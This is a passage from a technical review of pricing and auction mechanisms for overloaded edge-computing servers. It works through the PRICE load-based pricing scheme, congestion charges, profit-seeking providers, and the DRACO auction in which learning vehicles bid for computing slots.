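| 88% | 9.05 | 18.6 | doesn't fit | light runs for 9.05 |
| 96% | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | rejection |

At 50% load, for example, the heavy version would take the processor to 70%, so its price is 100 × (0.49 − 0.25) = 24. All three bids cover their prices, so the node runs the heavy version, which has the highest bid.

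The node moves to lighter versions as it fills because a version's price grows faster with its resource needs than its bid does. A version that needs 16 times as much of a resource has a load-based price more than 16 times as high, but its square-root bid is only 4 times as high. Under the two other bidding formulas that Gropengießer and colleagues used, the bid would be 8 times or 2 times as high.

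### Three servers under overload

Gropengießer and colleagues ran PRICE on three servers with 24 cores each and sent them far more work than they could do. Twelve client programs submitted tasks of four types (object detection, sensor fusion, language preprocessing and anomaly detection), each in five versions. The heaviest object detection version needed four cores, about seven times as many as the lightest. The servers were real, but the tasks' running times came from preset distributions.

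One baseline always ran the heaviest version. The other, a design by Park, Bae and colleagues (2024), also sets its price by adding up a marginal cost that rises with load, but it treats each task as a single fixed version, so the node can only accept or reject it.

PRICE typically accepted about 38 to 42% of the tasks, compared with 11 to 15% for Park and colleagues' design and 4 to 10% for the fixed version. The table gives the ranges over all client mixes and running-time distributions.

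| | PRICE | Park and colleagues | Always the heaviest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks accepted (60-second tasks, all price levels) | 32–44% | 9–15% | 4–11% |
| Processor use (30-second tasks, *K* = 1.5) | 70–85% | similar to PRICE in some settings | 35–45% |
| Revenue, *K* = 1 (30-second tasks) | $15–18 | $15–17 | $9–10 |
| Revenue, *K* = 1.5 (30-second tasks) | $18–23 | $16 | $5 |

Processor use under PRICE levelled off after about 200 seconds and did not swing between overload and idleness. The shape of the price curve had little effect on acceptance rates, which differed by only a few percentage points between linear, exponential and cubic curves. The price level mattered more. Doubling *K* from 1 to 2 cut PRICE's acceptance rate from roughly 40% to between 32 and 37% for tasks of constant length. PRICE's revenue advantage over Park and colleagues almost disappears at *K* = 1.

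The fixed-version baseline makes PRICE look better than it should. Gropengießer and colleagues attribute the baseline's low acceptance to a node close to capacity, but more than half the processor was idle. The baseline's acceptance rate fell by about half when *K* doubled, which suggests that prices turned most tasks away. A server without prices that accepted every heavy task it had room for might have doubled its processor use. At *K* = 1.5, that would have raised acceptance from 5–7% to perhaps 10–15%, still far below PRICE.

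Most of the gain comes from the lighter versions of tasks. Where PRICE and the design by Park and colleagues kept the processors about equally busy, PRICE accepted roughly three times as many tasks, so its average task must have been about a third of the size. A rough answer raises the acceptance rate as much as an accurate one, and the test did not measure how much quality customers lost.

It also did not include a server that switches to lighter versions as it fills up, without bids or payments. The results therefore show that flexible quality helps an overloaded node, but not how much the prices contributed.

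### Whose goal the price serves

Throughput and revenue are the provider's goals. PRICE is not designed to maximise social welfare, which would also count what the results are worth to the customers.

In the 50% row of the first table, the customer gains 1 from the heavy version after paying, 6.7 from the medium one and 7.25 from the light one, if the bids equal the customer's real values. If the price also equalled the harm to other customers, these gains would be each version's contribution to social welfare. The node runs the heavy version, which would then contribute the least.

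The load-based price need not match the harm a task causes others, because the provider chooses the curve and the price doesn't depend on how long the task runs. A 60-second task keeps others off its cores four times as long as a 15-second task, but the load charge is the same.

Customers with low bids also get more of the rejections when the node is busy. Among accepted tasks, quality was similar for high and low bidders, so a higher bid mostly improved the chance of being accepted. Gropengießer and colleagues leave fairness between customers to future work.

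### When an honest bid is a mistake

PRICE is not truthful, because the rule for choosing a version also gives customers a reason to hide their real values. Suppose the heavy version is worth 5.5 to a customer and its price is 5, while the light version is worth 4 and its price is 1. If the customer bids honestly, both bids are acceptable, the node runs the heavy version and the customer gains 0.5. If the customer leaves out the heavy bid, the node runs the light version, the customer gains 3 and the provider collects 1 instead of 5.

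Customers can't see the price in advance, so they don't know when they would gain by hiding a bid. Gropengießer and colleagues point out that sealed bids prevent customers from reacting to one another's offers. But the reply to every accepted task includes the version that ran and the amount charged. A customer that sends hundreds of tasks could learn from these replies what heavy versions cost at busy times.

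The problem comes from the choice between versions. When a task has only one version, its price depends on the load and the size of the task, and the bid decides only whether the task runs. Honest bidding is therefore the best strategy for that task, as in a second-price auction. The node could keep this property with several versions by running the version whose bid exceeds its price by the most. An honest customer would then get the version it would have picked from a price list. The provider would give up some revenue, 4 in the example above, but would have more capacity left to sell to others.

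The hardware test could not reveal such behaviour because the client programs used fixed formulas to calculate their bids from resource needs. Gropengießer and colleagues leave strategic repeated bidding to future work. Its effect on throughput isn't obvious. If many customers hid their heavy bids, the node would run lighter tasks and might accept more of them, but revenue would probably fall.

Customers could also understate the resources they need. Gropengießer and colleagues expect the node's monitoring to absorb differences between declared and actual use, which in their test came from random running times. A customer that deliberately understated its needs would pay less every time, unless the node limited each task to its declared share.

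### Charging exactly the harm

The textbook approach derives the price from the harm, as the charge of 4.5 did for the ten devices in the first section. According to *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021), a charge equal to the external cost of the last unit makes every equilibrium efficient if each additional unit of the activity does at least as much harm as the one before. The paper calls this a strong assumption, but a server with a queue satisfies it, because delay rises faster and faster as load grows.

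Li, Siew and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Pricing for Job Offloading in the MEC System*, derive the charge for such a server. At speed μ and load λ, one more job a second lengthens the average response time of 1/(μ − λ) by about 1/(μ − λ)², and the delay affects all λ jobs. If a second of delay costs each user *c*, the fee per job should therefore be

*c*λ/(μ − λ)².

For a server that can handle 10 jobs a second, the fee at a load of 5 jobs a second is worth 0.2 seconds of delay, which is also how long the job takes. At a load of 9, a job takes 1 second and the fee is worth 9 seconds, so a user who ignored the delay to others would ignore nine tenths of the total delay from its job.

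Li and colleagues then give the server two lanes, and jobs in the fast lane overtake those in the slow one. The fast lane's fee covers the delay that a job causes in both lanes. The slow lane's fee covers only the delay in its own lane, since slow jobs never hold up fast ones. With these fees, users who care more about time choose the fast lane, the others choose the slow one, and everyone offloads at the rate that maximises social welfare. Users don't have to report a value, and Li and colleagues call the prices incentive compatible, here meaning that the right lane is each user's best choice at the posted fees and delays.

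The server can set fees without knowing how much each user gains from offloading. It announces an expected delay for each lane and the fee that goes with it. Users then decide how much to offload, and the server compares the measured delay with the announced one. If the measured delay is longer, too many jobs have arrived, and the server announces a longer delay and a higher fee. It repeats this until the two delays match, and Li and colleagues prove that the process ends at the optimum.

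In a simulation of 100 users, half put a weight of 0.9 on time and half put a weight of 0.1. The fast lane's fee settled at about three times the slow lane's, and the average cost of a job was almost 30% lower than with local computing. Without fees, users offloaded more than was best for the group and were worse off on average. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) reaches a similar result for road networks where delay rises linearly with traffic. If each road charges a priority fee equal to the external cost, drivers' own choices produce the lowest total delay.

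The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that each user has a negligible effect on the delay. With a few large users, poor equilibria can remain despite the charge, as with the unequal clients in the first section. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that the worst equilibrium with a charge can be worse than the worst one without it.

Another difficulty is that users value money differently. According to *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), these charges make some networks more congested if some users value their time more than others do. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming only two kinds of user and a server that knows what a second of delay costs each kind.

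### Prices that a provider sets for profit

The operator in these models wants the best result for everyone, but a commercial provider may want revenue. Researchers often model this case as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. In *Price-Based Distributed Offloading for Mobile-Edge Computing with Computation Capacity Constraints* (2017), an edge cloud announces a price per processor cycle for each user. Each user then divides its data between its own device and the cloud to minimise delay plus payment. The cloud chooses the prices that earn the most revenue, given these responses and its limited capacity.

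A profit-seeking provider doesn't always do harm. In the first section's ten-device example, the provider's most profitable charge is just under 5, which is within the efficient range. All the devices have the same cost of local computing, so the provider can collect almost the whole gain from offloading and earns the most when that gain is largest.

The result changes when the devices differ. Suppose the ten devices have local computing costs of 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 3, and each of *n* offloaders still has a cost of *n* plus the charge.

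| Charge | Devices offloading | Total saving before charges | Provider's revenue | Devices' saving after charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 or 21 | 0 | 20 or 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 6.9 | 3 | 24 | 20.7 | 3.3 |

A charge of 4 gives the largest total saving. The provider prefers 6.9, because charging three devices that much brings in more than charging four devices less. The higher charge lowers the total saving by only 2, but it leaves the devices with a third of what they would keep at a charge of 4. The devices would be best off with no charge, as in the first section, unless the provider returned the money.

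*Hybrid Stackelberg Game and Diffusion-based Auction for Two-tier Agentic AI Task Offloading* (Zhong, Tong and colleagues, 2025) models nearby vehicles and roadside units that each set a price for their computing power. A vehicle with too much work decides what share to send to each, so a provider that raises its price risks losing part of the work to a competitor.

A profit-seeking provider may also prefer a price that does not depend on the current load. In *CAP*, by Chen, Javeed and colleagues, an edge operator rents out space for machine learning programs at a fixed price per program. It sets the price from estimates of how many users will come, how long they will stay and what they are willing to pay. Users know the price in advance, and the operator turns away any request that would break the response times it has promised to other users. In experiments, the design earned up to 40%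 more revenue than the baselines.

A price set for profit differs most from a charge for harm when the server is nearly empty. Chen, Javeed and colleagues calculate that the most profitable price in that case is half the highest amount that anyone would pay. Suppose 100 users value the service at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the server has room for all of them. At a price of 5, half of them buy, the operator earns 250, and the service produces benefits worth 375. At a price near zero, which is about equal to the external cost, everyone would buy and the benefits would be worth 500. PRICE's load-based price is also close to zero for a small task on an idle machine, so here it is closer to a charge for harm than to a price set for profit.

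## A second-price auction with the option to wait

PRICE charges customers according to a curve that the provider chooses in advance, whereas in an auction the customers' bids set the charge. Tan and colleagues, whose simulated vehicles appeared in the first section, designed an auction called DRACO in which vehicles bid for computing time on nearby or remote servers and can hold a request back to submit later. The operator wants few requests to fail and the load on its servers to stay steady, while the theorems concern social welfare.

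### One round of the auction

The agents are vehicles that regularly need computing services such as motion planning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction* (Tan, Khalili and colleagues, 2022), a longer treatment of the same auction, describes a vehicle that requests motion planning every 100 milliseconds. It uploads about 0.4 megabits of position data and road images and needs to receive its best positions for the next three seconds within 100 milliseconds.

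An admission unit at the roadside sells slots for each service separately, and a vehicle wants at most one slot per service in each round.

1. For each request, the vehicle decides whether to submit it now or wait.
2. If it submits, it sends the task details, the deadline, an estimate of the resources needed and a sealed bid. The bid can't exceed the money the vehicle has left.
3. If *n* slots are free, the *n* highest bids win, and each winner pays the (*n* + 1)th highest bid. The unit breaks ties at random.
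4. The unit assigns each winning request to a server. A server that can't finish a request before its deadline drops it.
5. A loser pays nothing and may bid again, up to a fixed number of times.

A vehicle that needs two services bids in two separate auctions. Under the full VCG mechanism, it would have to value every combination of services, and the number of combinations doubles with each service added. Separate auctions avoid this and lose nothing if two services together are worth the sum of their separate values, which Tan and colleagues assume. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Decision-Making* (Tan, 2023), also cites a guarantee for services that are worth less together than apart. Separate auctions then achieve at least a quarter of the best possible welfare, provided no vehicle bids more than a service is worth to it. DRACO's bidders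 can have good reason to bid more than that.

### What a vehicle tries to maximise

A vehicle's utility is the number it tries to make as large as possible. For one service, in the form that Tan gives in the thesis, it is

*u* = α × [*z*(*v − p*) − (1 − *z*)*c*] + (1 − α)*q* + *W*(1 − β).

Here α is 1 if the vehicle submits its request and 0 if it waits, and *z* is 1 if its bid wins and 0 if it loses. The table lists each outcome separately.

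| Outcome | What the vehicle gets | What the term should encourage |
|---|---|---|
| It submits and wins | *v − p*, the slot's value minus the price | High bids for valuable requests |
| It submits and loses | −*c*, a fixed penalty | Fewer bids with little chance of winning |
| It waits | *q*, a negative number | Waits that are not too long |
| Any of these | *W*(1 − β) on top | A lower load on the whole system |

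The first two terms are competitive, because only some vehicles can win and the losers' bids set the price. The penalty *c* represents the delay, energy use and radio traffic of a failed bid. Without it, a vehicle would lose nothing by submitting every request at once and trying again after each rejection. If waiting carried no penalty, it could hold back until prices fell. Each vehicle therefore has to choose between risking a failed bid now and accepting a delay.

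The last term is cooperative. It depends on β, the fraction of the system's capacity in use, which is the same for every vehicle, so a vehicle that holds back a request lowers β for all of them. The weight *W* determines how much β counts for a vehicle.

Tan and colleagues call *q* a cost but add it in the formula. A positive *q* would reward the vehicle for waiting, and every vehicle would wait whenever slots were plentiful. The formula works if *q* is negative, so a waiting cost of 0.3 means *q* = −0.3.

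A vehicle needs only three signals from the operator to calculate its utility after a round: whether its bid won, the final price and the system's utilisation. It already knows *v*, *c*, *q* and *W*. It never learns another vehicle's bid, value or budget, apart from the losing bid that becomes the price.

The operator doesn't pay the vehicle *W*(1 − β), and in the thesis the designer sets *W*, *c* and *q* when initialising the vehicles. Lower utilisation may still benefit an owner through shorter queues. But an owner who doesn't care about other people's queues could set *W* to zero without breaking any rule of the auction. So the shared term describes owners who already care about the system, and does not by itself give selfish owners a reason to care. A later design in the thesis lets each vehicle choose its own weight, including zero.

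The term *W*(1 − β) also doesn't steer requests towards quiet periods by itself, although *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses a similar vehicle auction, gives the aim as encouraging bids when utilisation is low. The term is linear, so a request that takes 5% of capacity lowers it by 0.05*W* whether the system is nearly idle or nearly full. The rest of the formula makes busy periods less attractive, because prices are higher then and bids fail more often.

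### When there is a slot for everyone

Contention is low when there are at least as many slots as requests. Tan and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because networks often have spare capacity. Every bid then wins, and the price is zero because there is no losing bid to set it. The only decision left is whether to submit or wait.

The slot's value does not affect this decision. In both 2022 papers, the formula has an extra term that subtracts *v* whenever the price is zero. The thesis omits that term, and its proof credits *v* to a vehicle whether it submits or waits. The thesis's version makes sense if a vehicle that waits still gets its service later and bears only the delay cost.

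If request *j* needs a fraction *sⱼ* of capacity, vehicle *i*'s utility, leaving out *v*, is then

*uᵢ* = (1 − αᵢ)*qᵢ* + *W*(1 − Σⱼ αⱼ*sⱼ*).

To prove that an equilibrium exists, Tan and colleagues show that this is a potential game, like the phones' choice of channels, with the potential

Φ = Σⱼ (1 − αⱼ)*qⱼ* + *W*(1 − Σⱼ αⱼ*sⱼ*).

The potential contains everyone's waiting costs and one copy of the shared term. The proof has three steps.

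1. Suppose vehicle *i* switches from waiting to submitting. It no longer bears its waiting cost, so its utility changes by −*qᵢ*, which is a gain because *qᵢ* is negative. The shared term falls by *Wsᵢ*.
2. In Φ, the other vehicles' waiting costs stay the same. Vehicle *i*'s own waiting cost disappears and the single shared term falls by *Wsᵢ*, so Φ changes by exactly as much as *uᵢ*.
3. Every selfish improvement therefore raises Φ, so the improvements must end at a Nash equilibrium, as they did for the phones.

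The proof is correct, but the game is simpler than a general potential game because the gain from submitting, −*qᵢ* − *Wsᵢ*, doesn't depend on what any other vehicle does. A vehicle should submit if its loss from waiting exceeds *W* times the share of capacity its request needs. Unlike the phones, which had to take turns and react to one another, each vehicle could make its best choice once, provided it knew that contention was low.

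### Ten vehicles that should wait

As with the ten devices in the first section, the equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose ten vehicles have one request each, *W* is 1, each request uses 5% of capacity and waiting costs 0.3. A vehicle that submits avoids the cost of 0.3 and lowers the shared term by 0.05, so it gains 0.25 whatever the others do, and all ten submit.

| Vehicles submitting | Utility of one that submits | Utility of one that waits | Total utility | Potential Φ |
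|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.70 | 7.0 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 6.0 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | – | 5.0 | 0.50 |

With all ten submitting, utilisation is 50% and each vehicle gets 0.5. If all ten waited, each would bear the cost of 0.3 but receive the full shared term, for a utility of 0.7. Every vehicle would be better off than if all submitted, but each would gain by being the first to submit.

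The potential Φ is largest at the equilibrium, but total utility is lowest there. The shared term enters the total ten times, because ten vehicles benefit from lower utilisation, but enters the potential only once. Each additional request therefore adds 0.25 to the potential and subtracts 0.2 from total utility. Tan and colleagues correctly claim only that the equilibrium is a local maximum of the potential. Their summary that the mechanism aligns private and system goals is harder to support here, because each vehicle considers only a tenth of the harm it causes.

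The operator can close the gap by charging each request its external cost. This is 0.45, because a request lowers the shared term by 0.05 for each of the nine other vehicles. A vehicle that would gain 0.25 from submitting before the charge then waits. The same charge is right for other waiting costs, because a vehicle then submits only if waiting would cost it more than 0.5, the total harm its request does to all ten vehicles, including itself.

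The auction can't produce this charge, because its winners pay for the bidders they displace, and when there is a slot for everyone, they displace nobody. PRICE would charge something here, because its price starts to rise as soon as the server has any load.

The example treats an empty system as the best outcome, which is true only within the static model. Requests that wait will come back, and if all ten return in the next round, the vehicles face the same choice again after one delay. In practice, waiting helps only if the load is lower later.

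### When there are too few slots

Under high contention, when there are more requests than slots, Tan and colleagues consider only rounds in which the vehicles submit, and assume *W* is small enough to leave out the shared term. A vehicle gets *v − p* if it wins and −*c* if it loses.

Because losing costs *c*, the vehicle is better off winning whenever

*v − p* > −*c*, that is, whenever *p* < *v + c*.

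The first section's argument for honest bidding then applies with *v + c* in place of *v*, so a vehicle's best bid is *v + c* whatever its rivals bid. The argument works for any number of bidders and slots, as long as each vehicle wants one slot and no budget limits its bid.

Suppose vehicles A and B compete for one slot, which is worth 10 to A and 9 to B. The penalty for losing is 1 for A and 3 for B.

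| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the slot | 10 | 9 |
| Penalty for losing | 1 | 3 |
| Best bid | 11 | 12 |
| Utility when both bid this way | −1 | −2 |
| Social welfare if this vehicle wins | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

B wins and pays 11 for a slot worth 9 to it, but losing would have left B worse off by 1 than winning. A values the slot more, but B is the right winner once the penalties count, because A's penalty is much smaller. If both had bid their values, A would have won and welfare would have been 7.

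This result depends on what the penalty is. Tan says it reflects actual overhead, such as the energy and communication needed to bid again, and such overhead reduces welfare. If the operator instead collected the penalty as a fee, the payment would cancel out in total welfare. Welfare would then be 10 if A won and 9 if B won, so the fee would have caused the wrong vehicle to win.

The welfare claim holds only if the price cancels out in the same way, which means counting the operator's income. Tan and colleagues instead define welfare as the bidders' total utility, which is −3 in this auction. If A and B both halved their bids, B would still win but would pay 5.5, and the total would rise to 2.5. Bidders always do better as a group when they pay less, so their best bids can't maximise that total.

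Both vehicles also end the round worse off than if they had no request, so the auction is not individually rational in the sense of the first section. A vehicle can wait instead of bidding, but waiting is costly too. Tan claims a weaker property, that a vehicle joins only if it expects to gain on average given its beliefs about the others. The rules don't guarantee such a gain, since a vehicle that never wins gets −*c* in every round it enters.

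### How budgets distort the bids

Now suppose B has only 10 left to spend. Its best bid is 10, the closest it can get to 12. A bids 11, wins and pays 10, and welfare falls from 8 to 7. The bidders' total utility is still −3, so the loss would not show up under the definition Tan and colleagues use.

They require a vehicle's value to be within its budget, and B meets this condition because its value of 9 is below its budget of 10. This would be enough if vehicles bid their values. But the penalty raises the best bid above the value, so the budget can limit the bid even when it covers the value.

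A budget can also limit average spending over many rounds instead of any single bid, which is closer to how Tan and colleagues treat it in their proof. They build on *Wireless Channel Allocation Using An Auction Algorithm* by Sun, Zheng and Modiano, which studied users with limited budgets bidding for a wireless channel in each time slot. Tan and colleagues add the price and the penalty for losing to each bidder's utility.

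When the budget limits average spending, a unit of money spent in one round can't help to win another. Let θ be the extra utility that one more unit of budget would bring, which is zero if the vehicle has money to spare. Paying a price of *p* then really costs the vehicle (1 + θ)*p*. Compared with losing, a win is worth

*v + c* − (1 + θ)*p*.

This falls as the price rises and reaches zero at *p* = (*v + c*)/(1 + θ), so that is the best bid. Tan and colleagues call the bid linear because it is a straight-line function of the value.

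The penalty and the budget push bids in opposite directions. A bids 11 if θ is zero, 10 if θ is 0.1 and less than 10 if θ is larger. The bid equals A's true value at θ = 0.1 only because the two distortions cancel.

If θ were the same for all vehicles, every bid would shrink by the same factor and the right vehicle would still win. When budgets differ, the wrong vehicle can win. If A has money to spare and B has a θ of 0.2, B bids 12/1.2 = 10 and A wins, with the same loss of welfare as under the limit on a single bid.

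This type of budget also makes bidding much harder. A vehicle that knows *v* and *c* can work out *v + c* by itself, but to find θ it has to know how much it will spend on average, which depends on the other vehicles' bids. A limit on each bid is easier to handle, since the best bid is then the smaller of *v + c* and the limit, whatever the other vehicles do.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that budgets and costs keep their auction from being truthful, but budgets are the more serious problem. With the penalty alone, each vehicle's best bid doesn't depend on the other bids and equals how much better winning is for it than losing. The operator can therefore rank vehicles correctly, even though the bids exceed the slots' values. With a budget, a bid no longer shows how much a vehicle would gain from winning, so the ranking can be wrong.

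They keep the second-price format because they expect it to maximise welfare anyway. *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares auctions whose bidders have private spending limits and finds that, when the limits are absolute, first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, yield higher expected social surplus than second-price auctions. One likely reason is that bidders who pay their own bids offer less than their values, so spending limits constrain them less often. The model has no losing penalty, so the comparison may not carry over fully, but it means the second-price rule can't be presumed efficient for vehicles with budgets.

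### What the theorems establish

Tan and colleagues state one theorem for each case. With low contention, the game is a potential game and its outcome is a Nash equilibrium. With high contention, the best bid is linear in the value, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium and welfare is maximal. Both theorems apply to the static setting, in which values, slots and bidders stay fixed.

Tan and colleagues' proof for high contention covers two bidders and one service, and they say it extends easily to more. They are right when budgets don't bind, because the argument for bidding *v + c* holds for any number of bidders. An equilibrium then exists without further proof, since every vehicle has a best bid whatever the others bid.

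The proof is weaker where budgets matter, for several reasons.

- It limits a vehicle's expected payment to the highest bid the vehicle would ever make. A winner never pays more than its own bid, so this limit can't bind, and θ would always be zero. The formula with θ is useful only if the budget is a separate and tighter limit on average spending.
- One step assumes that nobody bids above its value, in order to show that bidders don't expect a loss. That contradicts the resulting formula whenever θ is less than *c/v*, which for B means less than one third.
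- The proof that an equilibrium exists assumes the same penalty for both bidders.

The longer article gives no separate argument for the claim about welfare. In the thesis, Tan includes the claim by describing an equilibrium as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other and also maximise total utility. But best responses need not maximise total utility, as the case of the ten vehicles shows for low contention and B's budget shows for high contention. The claim is correct if budgets don't bind, penalties are real costs and the operator's income counts towards total utility.

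Tan and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium allocates as much capacity as possible if each vehicle's value is a linear function of the resources its request needs and every bidder has some chance of winning. They call this Pareto optimal, but the auction here maximises the total size of the winning requests. They compare the equilibrium only with allocations that divide capacity between the two bidders in the same proportion.

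The first condition makes the result plausible. When value rises with size, the highest bids come from the largest requests, and admitting those fills the servers. But filling the servers does not necessarily serve the most vehicles. If a server has room for either one request of 30 units or ten of 3, both options use the same capacity, but admitting the large request serves nine fewer vehicles.

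The proof also fixes the constants in the linear function so that the penalty part of the bid drops out. With unequal penalties, a small request can win only because of its penalty. If A's request needs 10 units and B's needs 9, each worth 1 per unit, B still wins with its bid of 12. This maximises welfare but uses less capacity, so the auction can't maximise both in this round.

### Waiting when slots are scarce

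The theorem for high contention covers only rounds in which the vehicles submit, so it leaves out the option to wait. This option changes the result for A and B. Suppose each loses 0.5 by waiting and they know each other's values and penalties. The table leaves out later rounds and uses the thesis version of the utility, in which a vehicle that bids alone gets the slot for free and keeps its full value.

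| A | B | A's utility | B's utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| submits | submits | −1 | −2 | 8 |
| submits | waits | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| waits | submits | −0.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| waits | waits | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each vehicle would rather wait if the other submits, and submit if the other waits. So there are two equilibria, and in each of them exactly one vehicle submits. Welfare is higher in both equilibria than when both vehicles submit, because nobody pays a losing penalty. This is the benefit Tan and colleagues want from waiting.

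But the best outcome is now for A to submit and B to wait, the opposite of the result when both bid. The rules don't lead the vehicles to that equilibrium instead of the other one, and the bids can't help because only one vehicle makes a bid. The auction selects the better of the vehicles that bid but doesn't influence which ones bid.

The definition of contention also varies. The two papers compare the number of slots with all the requests that vehicles have, while the thesis compares it with only the requests they submit. Under the thesis's definition, two vehicles competing for one slot are in high contention if both submit and in low contention if one waits, so the vehicles' own choices determine which theorem applies.

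Repeated rounds bring another complication. Bae, Beigman and colleagues, in *Sequential Bandwidth and Power Auctions for Spectrum Sharing*, point out that second-price auctions no longer have an efficient equilibrium in dominant strategies when an auctioneer sells several identical units one after another. In DRACO, a loser can bid again before its deadline. Suppose it expects to gain *g* from doing so. Losing now gives it *g − c* instead of −*c*, and its best bid is

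*v + c − g*.

If B expects to gain 4 from the next round, it should bid 8 instead of the 12 the slot is worth to it. A vehicle close to its deadline has no next round, so its *g* is zero and it bids the full 12. Urgent requests therefore tend to outbid those that can wait, which is useful for the operator. However, *g* depends on how many vehicles will bid in the next round and how much they will bid, so a vehicle again needs to predict what its rivals will do.

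In the static case without binding budgets, a vehicle needs to know only its own value and penalty. With budgets, waiting and later rounds, it also needs estimates of θ, *g* and whether the others will submit, and it can't read any of these directly from the operator's three signals. Tan notes that the theorem establishes equilibria "without any guarantee of convergence", and cites a proof that even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard to find in simultaneous auctions of this kind when bidders don't know one another's values. DRACO therefore has each vehicle learn from its own results when and how much to bid.

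## What happened when vehicles learned to bid

The theorems for DRACO assume that the values, slots and bidders are fixed, but on a road all of these change. The number of free slots depends on how much work the servers accepted earlier, so the bids in one round affect the next. The admission unit receives the remote site's load data late, and requests use more or less capacity than the vehicles estimated, so the unit can sell a slot on a server that turns out to be too busy. A vehicle's rivals also adjust their bids as they gain experience, and the best bid in one round may be a poor one in the next.

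### Inside the learner

Tan and colleagues gave each vehicle a learning program with two models. One predicts what the vehicle usually does, and the other proposes the best response to its rivals' current behaviour. A round has five steps.

1. The program records its open requests, with their type, size and deadline, and what it can see of the system, such as the utilisation and the number of bidders. It also records the last prices and its own last utility.
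2. The behaviour model, a small neural network, reads the requests and the system data and predicts the vehicle's usual action. It learns by imitating the vehicle's own past actions.
3. The best-response model reads several recent rounds at once, including the prices, and proposes an action. The prices are its only evidence of what other vehicles bid.
4. The program combines the two proposals and acts.
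5. It receives the result, calculates its utility and trains both models.

An action consists of a bid and a number that controls waiting. If the number is above a threshold, the vehicle submits its request; otherwise it waits for a time that depends on the number. Tan and colleagues set the threshold by hand, and a higher threshold holds back more requests.

The best-response model uses a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. It has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor outputs the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over bids and waiting numbers, and draws an action from it. The critic estimates *V*(*S*), the vehicle's long-run prospects in situation *S*. After the round, the program calculates

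δ = *u* − *ū* + *V*(*S′*) − *V*(*S*),

where *u* is the utility it has just earned, *ū* is its recent average, and *S* and *S′* are the situations before and after. Suppose a vehicle earns 3 against an average of 2, but its prospects drop from 5.5 to 5 because the servers have filled up. Then δ is 0.5, so the action turned out better than expected, and the actor makes similar actions more likely. If δ is negative, it makes them less likely. Because the formula includes future prospects, a vehicle can learn to accept a loss now for a better position later.

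### How the two models combine

Fictitious self-play mixes average behaviour with best responses. With best responses alone, vehicles can keep reacting to one another without settling. If every vehicle learns from a crowded round to wait, the next round is empty, and every vehicle then learns to submit. Vehicles that mostly follow their average behaviour change more slowly, so their rivals can learn from steadier behaviour.

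The weight on the best response, η, is 1/*t* in round *t*, so it falls from 1 towards zero. In Tan and colleagues' text, the vehicle plays the best response with probability η and its usual action otherwise, but in their pseudo-code it plays an average of the two, with weight η on the best response. If the usual bid is 8, the best response is 12 and η is a quarter, the first rule gives a bid of 12 with probability a quarter and 8 otherwise, while the second always gives 9.

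Both versions have a flaw if followed to the letter. The behaviour model trains on the vehicle's past actions, which already contain the model's own earlier predictions. Suppose a vehicle bids 4 in the first round, the best bid is 12 from then on, and the behaviour model returns the exact average of all past bids. Under the blending rule, the second bid is halfway between 4 and 12, which is 8. The average is now 6, and the third bid is two thirds of that plus one third of 12, which is 8 again. Every later bid is also 8, so the vehicle never gets closer to 12. If it averaged only its past best responses, its usual bid would approach 12.

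The simulated vehicles did improve, so the real program presumably differs from this, for example by dropping old actions from its memory. The group's later *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning* describes a weight that increases over time, which would avoid the problem.

### What the convergence results cover

When contention is low, DRACO's game is a potential game, and Tan and colleagues rely on other researchers' proof that an actor-critic learner reaches a Nash equilibrium in such games. But the proof covers only actor-critic learning, and DRACO's vehicles combine it with a model of their own past behaviour. Even where the proof applies, the equilibrium may be a poor one, as it was for the ten vehicles in the previous section.

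Tan and colleagues do not analyse convergence under high contention. Fictitious self-play is guaranteed to converge only in certain classes of games. This game has many players, a continuous range of bids and interests that are partly shared and partly opposed, and they acknowledge that the vehicles may not reach an equilibrium. They defend the method by its results, saying that it did much better than reinforcement learning alone. A steady failure rate in simulation shows that performance has stabilised, but a vehicle might still gain by changing its strategy.

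### Thirty vehicles and two sites

The first simulation had 30 stationary vehicles, an edge site and a remote site. Requests needed 3 or 30 units of capacity, or both in sequence, and had deadlines of 50 or 300 milliseconds. The sites' capacity ranged from 50 to 230 units, and contention was low from about 100 units upward. Each vehicle was equally likely to start with a high or a low budget. After a rejection, it could bid again either once or up to five times.

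The baseline used the same load balancer, but its vehicles did not learn. Their requests all had the same priority, so the admission unit handled them in order of arrival. A request counts as a failure if the unit rejects it or a server can't finish it in time.

| Measure | With learning vehicles | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 40% fewer on average | biggest gain with one repeat bid |
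| Repeat bids | 32% fewer on average | up to five repeat bids |
| Capacity needed for the same failure rate | up to 38% less | low contention, one repeat bid |
| Use of the remote site | up to 18% higher | high contention, one repeat bid |
| Variation in the remote site's load | up to 21% lower | all capacities |

These are relative changes. In one training run with a capacity of 60, for example, 14% of requests failed with learning vehicles and 20% without, a reduction of 30%. The advantage shrank when vehicles could bid five times, because the baseline vehicles could get their requests accepted by bidding repeatedly. When capacity was scarce, both kinds of vehicle bid again about equally often. Learning reduced repeat bids mainly when capacity was larger.

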